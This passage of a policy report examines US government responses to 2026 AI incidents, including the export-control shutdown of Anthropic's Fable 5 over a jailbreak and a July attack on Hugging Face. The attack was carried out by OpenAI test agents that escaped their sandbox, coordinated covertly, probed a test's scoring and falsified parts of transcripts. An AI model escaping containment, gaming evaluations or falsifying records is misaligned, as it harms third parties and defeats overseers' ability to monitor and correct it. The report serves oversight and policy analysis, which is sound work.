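Anthropic shut the models down less than five hours after the letter arrived. The letter led to a complete shutdown only because Anthropic ran the models on its own service and could not tell Americans from foreigners. A company that verified nationality could have kept serving its American customers, and no export order could have recalled an open-weight model.

### The technical evidence

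Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at the findings and that officials felt they had "proof" (*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*). A US official told Axios that the government had also run its own tests. The government has not published the tests or their results.

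Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models listed, including the small and inexpensive Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. However, Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's reaction seemed out of proportion. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders need a model to answer. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar case in an open letter.

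The administration still had a reasonable argument. The first outputs from a jailbroken model may not show the full extent of what it can do. Fable 5 had the same abilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and officials could not rule out that a method for bypassing one safeguard would also bypass others. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they had not reached the level of Mythos. But the administration's argument concerned what might have happened. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, and the government has not publicly produced one.

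Nobody had an agreed way to settle the question, because there was no common standard for how serious a jailbreak is. After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed to score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
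- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone could find or obtain the technique.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score close to zero on capability gain. It might score higher on discoverability, since Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. A government using such a scale would still have to decide what score justifies a shutdown.

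CAISI's tests mattered more for the models' return than for their withdrawal. A US official told Axios that Anthropic sent engineers to Washington with changes it hoped would resolve the matter, but that CAISI and the NSA judged the changes insufficient and the company had to do more. The final fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

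This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that CAISI praised both the old safeguards and the new ones. CAISI may have thought the old safeguards were very good overall but wanted this particular gap closed. If so, its opinion would have supported a quick repair more than an immediate shutdown. Because of the publication halt, outsiders have only summaries of that opinion from Anthropic and an anonymous official.

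### The legal power

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for certain exports. The Commerce Department often sends these letters to chip companies when a particular buyer may be involved in weapons work, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

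He cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

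Both grounds are open to challenge:

- **The model.** Earlier rules dealt with a model's weights (its parameters) or source code. Commerce had never treated the model itself as a controlled technology.
- **Remote access.** Customers send requests to Anthropic's computers and never receive the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that using software remotely in this way is not an export. A bill in Congress would extend its authority to remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that authority now.
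- **Geography.** The regulation is about particular countries, but the letter applied to Canadians and Britons as much as to Chinese citizens.
- **Procedure.** Four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

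Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Anthropic itself complied and negotiated, so the administration got what it wanted within hours without first having to defend its reading of the law. Another company might not comply so readily.

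### The return of the models

On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 went back online the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

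In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter seen by Reuters and summarized by DW. Lutnick said he could restore the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed. The government obtained a reporting commitment from one company by bargaining with it privately. As the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out, this gives the next company no clear guidance.

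Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and substantial computing power. These commitments would ease some of CAISI's shortages but would also make the government more dependent on a company whose products it is supposed to judge.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 generally available on June 26. Before releasing it, OpenAI showed the model to the government, which asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI shared the partners' names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a public post. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green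 light" for a broad launch.

The limited release resembled the trusted-partner stage in the June order, but OpenAI was following a procedure that did not yet formally exist. The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework. OpenAI was not under an export order, but it had just seen two Anthropic models withdrawn.

### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration is in effect licensing AI models, because it now determines what standards a new model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. He made this case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and returned to the subject in Lawfare in October with *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. No single step amounts to licensing,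 but a company that declines a "voluntary" request risks export controls. Conner worries that a president could use this power to favor a political party or a company in which his family has invested, or to make secret demands about what a model may say.

Critics with different politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post published by the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the order as an involuntary preapproval system labeled as voluntary. An administration official came close to agreeing in June, telling Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

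The administration makes its formal denial in section 3(c) of the order. Officials also present the action against Anthropic as an exception. One told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", and Sacks denied that the action was related to the Pentagon's earlier dispute with the company.

Conner overstates the legal conflict in calling the June 12 action a stark contradiction of the order. Section 3(c) states only that the new framework does not authorize mandatory licensing, and section 5 preserves each department's existing powers, which Lutnick relied on. The disclaimer in section 3(c) therefore protects developers much less than it seems to, because the government can keep the framework voluntary and still use export controls against a company that stays out of it.

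The delay of GPT-5.6 is better evidence of licensing than the withdrawal of Fable 5. OpenAI consulted officials beforehand and held back GPT-5.6's general release until they agreed, whereas the government withdrew Fable 5 after its release, which is more like a product recall. Still, the delay was a single case lasting 12 days, during a tense month and before the framework was finished. It shows that the administration could get a leading developer to wait, but not that every powerful model now needs permission.

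A normal licensing system would also include published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal. Most critics want these safeguards and accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic said so on the day of the shutdown, while objecting to how the government had carried it out. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

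### What remains secret

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, can see the details, according to an article excerpted in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

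The arguments for keeping some of CAISI's tests and results private also apply to the classified benchmark, but not to the rules on who qualifies as a trusted partner, how long officials have to respond or how a developer can contest a decision. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests combining classified tests with a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know whether to expect a review. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

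In October, Conner noted that the secrecy leaves unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could also weaken testing in the United States. If the framework keeps the British institute out until the American review is over, developers will lose one of their best outside testers when models are easiest to fix.

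## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack and Washington's response

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No human had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents were looking for a way to cheat on the test.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given software with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. It also switched off some of the safeguards on its public models to measure the models' full abilities. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the family that the administration had just cleared for a broad launch, played a smaller part.

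Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and its agents rarely gave up.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a colleague from the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack.

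METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI (2026) had at first described them as trying to get the test solutions. Many agents already had the right answer, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

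The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet from OpenAI's research systems; around this time an internal team notices some of the activity |
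| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over an internal service, and shuts it down for repair |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has told law enforcement |
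| July 19 | Agents break into OpenAI's own research systems; OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |
| October 4 | President Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| October 16 | CISA and the NSA issue voluntary guidance on test environments |
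| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

### Who detected the attack

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Its monitoring system uses AI to separate real threats from routine security data, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents had been moving through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes any day of the week, which suggests the first signals may have gone unread for a while.

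OpenAI had several chances to notice that something was wrong before the attack began. The clearest came on June 27, when, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff correctly traced an alert to agents using a message board to move through the network but decided that the test did not need to stop. A different team had already seen agents post messages and reach the internet in late May. But the people who led the response to the July 5 outage did not understand the significance of the message board. They repaired the damaged service, and testing resumed two days later.

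OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert that started its investigation on July 19 was about a separate break-in to its own research systems. OpenAI might have learned of its role anyway, because Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence.

OpenAI has since expanded the monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It says the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is a weak test because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. A page would also have achieved little if the responders had judged it as they judged the June alert.

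There is no public evidence that any federal agency detected the agents, and none was in a good position to do so. The June executive order covers models being prepared for release, and CAISI also works mainly on models that developers have released or plan to release. OpenAI could therefore have followed the whole federal procedure without showing the government the research model behind most of the attack.

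The British AI Security Institute did catch similar behavior in its own tests. On August 4 it disclosed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had interacted with real outside accounts and services, according to a letter to OpenAI from Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 28 colleagues. But the institute had records of those tests because it ran them, and no agency had such records of OpenAI's internal tests.

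### When the government found out

Hugging Face, the victim, had notified law enforcement by July 16, within five days of the start of the attack. Sources identified the agency as the FBI in a Reuters article published in The Straits Times, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Hugging Face could report that AI agents had broken in, but it did not yet know which company's model they used. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation.

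It is not publicly known when OpenAI first told a government agency about the attack. The company contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The event table in its technical report lists no contact with any government body. On August 10, Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI whether it had shared information with law enforcement or government agencies. OpenAI replied on August 31, and Casar (2026) wrote back that OpenAI had not named any agencies in its reply.

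OpenAI may still have told someone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington in the last week of July to press for a fast rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Officials could have questioned him in person, but by then they could also have read about the attack in the news.

CISA's role is even harder to trace. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaws its agents had exploited in JFrog's software. In the August letter, Casar asked whether OpenAI had also told CISA, which could have warned other users. Some states set reporting deadlines for AI developers, but CISA was still finalizing a federal incident-reporting regulation in September, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

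An earlier break-in is a harder test of whether victims are told, because the victim did not notice it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

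A strict reporting deadline would not necessarily have helped Australia, because the 24-hour limit proposed for AI incidents starts when an incident is discovered. If OpenAI discovered the breach only when it reviewed old records, it could have met that deadline and still left the Australian government uninformed for about three months. If it knew in June, the lack of an enforceable deadline mattered much more. A duty to report would therefore work best alongside a duty to monitor agents and review their logs.

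A case like the Medicare one could easily happen in the United States. In Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), former officials and security experts point to aging systems, contractors and the agencies' own use of AI as possible ways in. An agency that did not notice an intrusion would depend on the developer to tell it.

### Diagnosis with a Chinese model

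To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial frontier models, which meant sending them real attack commands, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), a leading US company had made the model that Hugging Face tried, but Hugging Face did not name it.

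Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. The model helped the company finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running it locally also meant that Hugging Face didn't have to send stolen credentials and attack data to another company.

By coincidence, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 the day after Hugging Face's disclosure. CAISI had found the model permissive when it worked as an agent. Attackers could exploit that permissiveness, but it may have helped Hugging Face.

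Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised defenders to choose a capable model in advance and have it ready to run on their own machines. About a week after Hugging Face could have used the help, OpenAI admitted it to a program that gives trusted defenders more access to its models' hacking abilities.

The same advice applies to the FBI and CISA. CAISI already receives American models with reduced safeguards for its tests, so the government had access to the kind of model Hugging Face lacked. There is no public sign that anyone offered to use one to help Hugging Face, and CAISI's agreements with developers may not allow that use.

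Hugging Face could determine what the agents had done, but investigators needed OpenAI's logs to learn whose agents they were and why they had done it. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike as well as METR and Redwood Research, and it named no government body among its outside reviewers. No public record shows that CAISI took part in the diagnosis. The center had no permanent head at the time, and loss of control is not among its listed priorities.

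METR's work gives some idea of what CAISI would have needed. The investigators received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. For this one investigation, they used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, equal to 4% of CAISI's annual appropriation. Some of the evidence was also unreliable, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

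### Who could have ordered a halt

The most consequential decision came on June 27, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The published reports did not settle why it continued the test and training after finding the message board, a criticism that Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes.

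There is no sign that any federal official knew about the alert, so apparently none could have overruled the staff that day. Even an informed official might have lacked the authority. CISA can only advise private companies. The export-control letter that took two Anthropic models off the market in June restricted foreigners' access to them, and a similar letter probably could not stop a company's American employees from running an internal test.

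The government's best chance to make a difference would have been between July 13 and July 19, when OpenAI's agents were still running. An order to stop them would have prevented the break-in to the company's own research systems. To prevent the attack on Hugging Face, an official would have had to take the June alert more seriously than OpenAI's staff did. This would have required someone who understood how such agents behave and had the authority to give the company orders. Few people in Washington have both, because of the expertise–authority gap.

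OpenAI has since tightened its rules. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also drawing up a protocol that specifies who may stop a test and who coordinates notifying affected outsiders "where appropriate". The published outline sets no deadline for telling a government.

### Who contained it

Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI credits Hugging Face with stopping the attack. But according to METR, many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12 for reasons the investigators could not determine, so part of the attack may have ended with those runs.

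On July 19, OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the first alert. During those hours, agents gained control of machines in its research network. Responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and started rebuilding the affected systems. By July 23 they had reported the whole family of research models shut down, but they later found another version and shut it down on July 29.

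Some of the agents that broke into OpenAI's systems on July 19 ran on a different internal model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. They used keys and code left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access, so containment required a thorough cleanup as well as cutting off the first group of agents.

There is no public evidence that a federal agency helped with any of this. Federal help would probably have made little difference, since both companies controlled their own machines and had capable security staff. A rural hospital would have needed far more help, and CISA was short of people to provide it. In September, at least 250 CISA recruits were still waiting for final clearance, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans' Way of Life at Risk*.

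### Who investigated

OpenAI investigated itself and decided what outsiders could examine. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded the warning signs in May and the July 19 break-in. The inquiry also did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident.

OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from METR's report. METR states that, apart from cases marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment other than the free credits, and it praised the company for sharing more data when asked. But it also acknowledges that worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgment while drafting and editing. A crash investigator with a legal right to the wreckage does not have this worry, because the investigation does not depend on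 a company's invitation.

Members of Congress responded mostly with letters. On July 31, Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked OpenAI for a briefing. The same day, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for a full investigation and blamed the lack of binding federal rules.

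In his letter of August 10, Casar asked OpenAI 23 questions and requested the logs. OpenAI answered a week after his deadline and did not release the logs. Casar complained that the company had also failed to say how often its models had gained unauthorized internet access, or whether, as Reuters had reported, monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests.

In September the inquiries became more pointed. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, cited evidence that the agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate and had done more than OpenAI had disclosed. He was also troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. A day later, Axios reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had opened a subcommittee investigation and given Altman until October 1 to answer 16 questions.

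Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) later reported that agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and searched the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. OpenAI's August report had described agents using exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but said OpenAI had no evidence of a connection with the July attack. METR could not check this because May was outside the period it was allowed to study.

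### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's main response came in the autumn with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which leading technology companies agreed to police themselves voluntarily. Trump wrote that they had "confirmed their responsibilities to the American People", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

A voluntary accord cannot give an agency the right to see a company's logs or to stop its tests. It might encourage companies to share warnings earlier, but companies were already policing themselves on June 27, when OpenAI's staff had the relevant evidence and made the wrong decision.

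The Super Intelligence Force followed on October 4. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, had become director of national intelligence on August 3, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Clayton, a lawyer, helped set up his firm's cybersecurity practice and led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term.

The force's three vice chairs are Emil Michael, who became the Pentagon's research chief in 2025; Scott Kupor, who took over the federal personnel office the same year; and Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission. The members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the senior White House aides Susie Wiles and Richard Walters, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The outside participants include David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former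 secretary of state.

A group this senior could get a decision made within hours, which CAISI cannot do. But the reported members do not include the head of CISA or CAISI, or anyone known for testing frontier models, so they will have to get that expertise from their staff, the agencies or the AI companies. They also plan to consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

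Under its charter, the force must review how the government receives reports of hacks, breaches and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". Its report is due about February 1, 2027, though the administration may extend the force's work or transfer it to an agency.

It makes sense for the review to cover reporting, because the FBI heard about the attack from the victim. The charter's reported question about mandatory breach notification fits poorly with the restriction to existing powers, since a general duty to notify would probably need a new law. The force could still recommend such a law, but officials told the Wall Street Journal that it would treat industry as the main manager of AI risks. Clayton expects reporting mechanisms to come out of "dialogue". He also stressed the danger of falling behind foreign adversaries, so he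 may be reluctant to propose anything that would slow American developers.

On October 16, CISA and the NSA published more specific guidance on securing the environments in which developers test their models. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed cybersecurity advice on the subject. The guidance directly addresses the weakness that let the agents out, but developers are not required to follow it.

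Two days earlier, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, had urged the administration to go further and require safety standards and independent testing, including tests of whether models try to escape their sandboxes, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). Such a test might have exposed the research model's behavior if the requirement had also covered models for internal use.

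### California's lawsuit

On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). OpenAI has called the attack unprecedented and may argue this in its defense. But the state can use OpenAI's own reports as evidence that the company had warnings, above all the June 27 alert and the unauthorized internet access that a team noticed in May.

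The suit could also produce information that the letters from Congress did not. If it reaches discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence, California can demand logs and internal messages and question the employees who let the test continue. That could take years, and OpenAI could settle before much of the evidence becomes public.

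## State incident-reporting laws and bills in Congress

California had an AI incident-reporting law in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but state officials said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. Congress has not passed a comparable law, though members have proposed a national reporting requirement and a larger, permanent CAISI.

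### What the state laws require

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

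A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of incident, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) adds a fourth:

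- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert safety controls.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to alert the authorities.

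Under the statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, a report includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. This would be enough to alert an official to the incident, but not to determine much about its cause.

Unlike the June executive order, SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. The research model behind most of the July attack was internal, so California officials had a better chance than federal officials of learning about it beforehand. But the developers write these assessments themselves, and an assessment of catastrophic risk need not mention test agents that repeatedly get onto the internet.

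New York's RAISE Act gives large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires large developers, from 2028, to have an independent auditor examine each year whether they comply with their safeguards. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes this requirement as the first of its kind in any state.

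The fines are small for companies of this size. Only California's attorney general can bring a case there, seeking up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods 2025). New York's maximum for a first violation is also $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue.

### Who reads the reports

Cal OES, better known for handling earthquakes and wildfires, takes AI incident reports through a portal on its California Cybersecurity Integration Center's page. The public can also use the portal, so an employee or a victim can report an incident that the developer has kept secret.

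The page gives no staff or budget for this work and no count of reports received. The first public information about the reports should appear in 2027, when Cal OES must begin publishing anonymized yearly summaries. The office has at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53.

In New York, the reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The department has long experience examining companies that are reluctant to disclose problems, but frontier AI is new to it. Developers do not have to report incidents to the office until the law takes effect.

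### The July attack under a 15-day and a 72-hour deadline

The attack on Hugging Face didn't kill or injure anyone, which rules out two of California's four categories, and it caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The deception category is the closest fit because OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts, but it is unclear whether they did so to get around OpenAI's controls.

Suppose the law had covered the attack anyway. The deadline would then have depended on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident, and there are several candidates:

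| Event that starts the clock | 72 hours end | 15 days end |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26: a team notices agents on the internet | About May 29 | About June 10 |
| June 27: staff trace an alert to the agents' message board | June 30 | July 12 |
| July 5: OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service | July 8 | July 20 |
| July 20: OpenAI links its agents to the attack | July 23 | August 4 |

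The deadlines most naturally run from July 20, when OpenAI learned of the attack. Both would then fall after OpenAI's public announcement on July 21, so a state official could have learned the main facts sooner from the news.

A report could have helped prevent the attack only if the law had required OpenAI to report the earlier warning signs. If the reporting deadlines had run from June 27, a report would have been due in New York 11 days before the attack began and in California on the second day of the attack. The definition of an incident therefore mattered more than the length of the deadline, though the deadline would also have mattered if the definition had included near misses.

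If Cal OES had received a report at the end of June, it could have asked OpenAI whether the test was still running and what was keeping the agents contained, and it could have warned state agencies and other companies. It could not have ordered OpenAI to stop, because SB 53's penalty is a fine that the attorney general has to seek. The law also restricts reports about internal models to staff who need to know, which protects trade secrets but might slow a warning.

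Cal OES could probably have helped most by comparing reports with the FBI. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement by July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. An official who had also read a June report from OpenAI about agents spreading through its network would have had an obvious reason to call the company, four days before OpenAI made the connection itself. But the two reports would have gone to different governments, and one government would have had to share its report with the other.

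New York's financial regulator could have warned the banks it supervises to check for similar intrusions. An Illinois audit would have been too slow to help in July, but in an earlier one, the auditor might have asked who at OpenAI had the authority to stop a test. But if OpenAI's own safeguards included no rule on this, an auditor who checked only compliance might have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI has since asked California to widen SB 53. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could break through another company's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This closely describes the July attack, so the request concedes more than a general call for regulation would. The requirement would still not cover an agent that escapes without damaging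 anyone else, unless "could" is read broadly.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. Singer and colleagues instead see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better laws later. Companies choose and disclose their own safety practices, and the government checks the disclosures. This approach depends on the evidence reaching the government, but the first prominent case did not meet the law's definition of a reportable incident. The Carnegie report urges California to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents, and lists how to sort incoming reports among the choices the state has to make early.

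### H.R. 9363 and a permanent CAISI

The bill closest to giving the federal government more capacity is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would write CAISI into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026.

Obernolte argues mainly for continuity. He told a hearing in January that it was unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency for the same work, MeriTalk reports. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported writing the center into law but wanted it to focus on standards.

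The text before the committee, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), mostly preserves what CAISI already does. Developers would still volunteer their models for testing, and the center would have no power to make or enforce rules. Several provisions would change its position, though:

- **Access to decisions.** The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council.
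- **Publication.** The director could publish evaluations at their own discretion, but could not reveal information from a company without its consent.
- **Pay.** The center could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual rules and pay them as much as the vice president.
- **Protection for companies.** No federal, state or local government could use what a company tells the center to regulate the company's related activities.

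The first of these bills addresses the gap between expertise and authority. CAISI had only a marginal role in the June decision on Anthropic's models, and under this bill its director would at least have been in the meeting.

The protection for companies might make a developer more willing to tell CAISI about an escaped agent, because California could not use the disclosure against it. But officials who learned of a danger this way might be unable to act on it. The bill does not require incident reporting, so it would mainly help with diagnosis and decision.

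H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The amount is twice CAISI's current appropriation but less than the $27 million the administration requested for 2027. The center would close five years after the bill became law unless Congress renewed it.

Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15 experts. Transformer attributes the withdrawal of the funding amendment to a House rule that prevented the bill from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's $20 million ceiling. The committee's chairman, Brian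 Babin, said he supported more money but did not want to endanger the bill.

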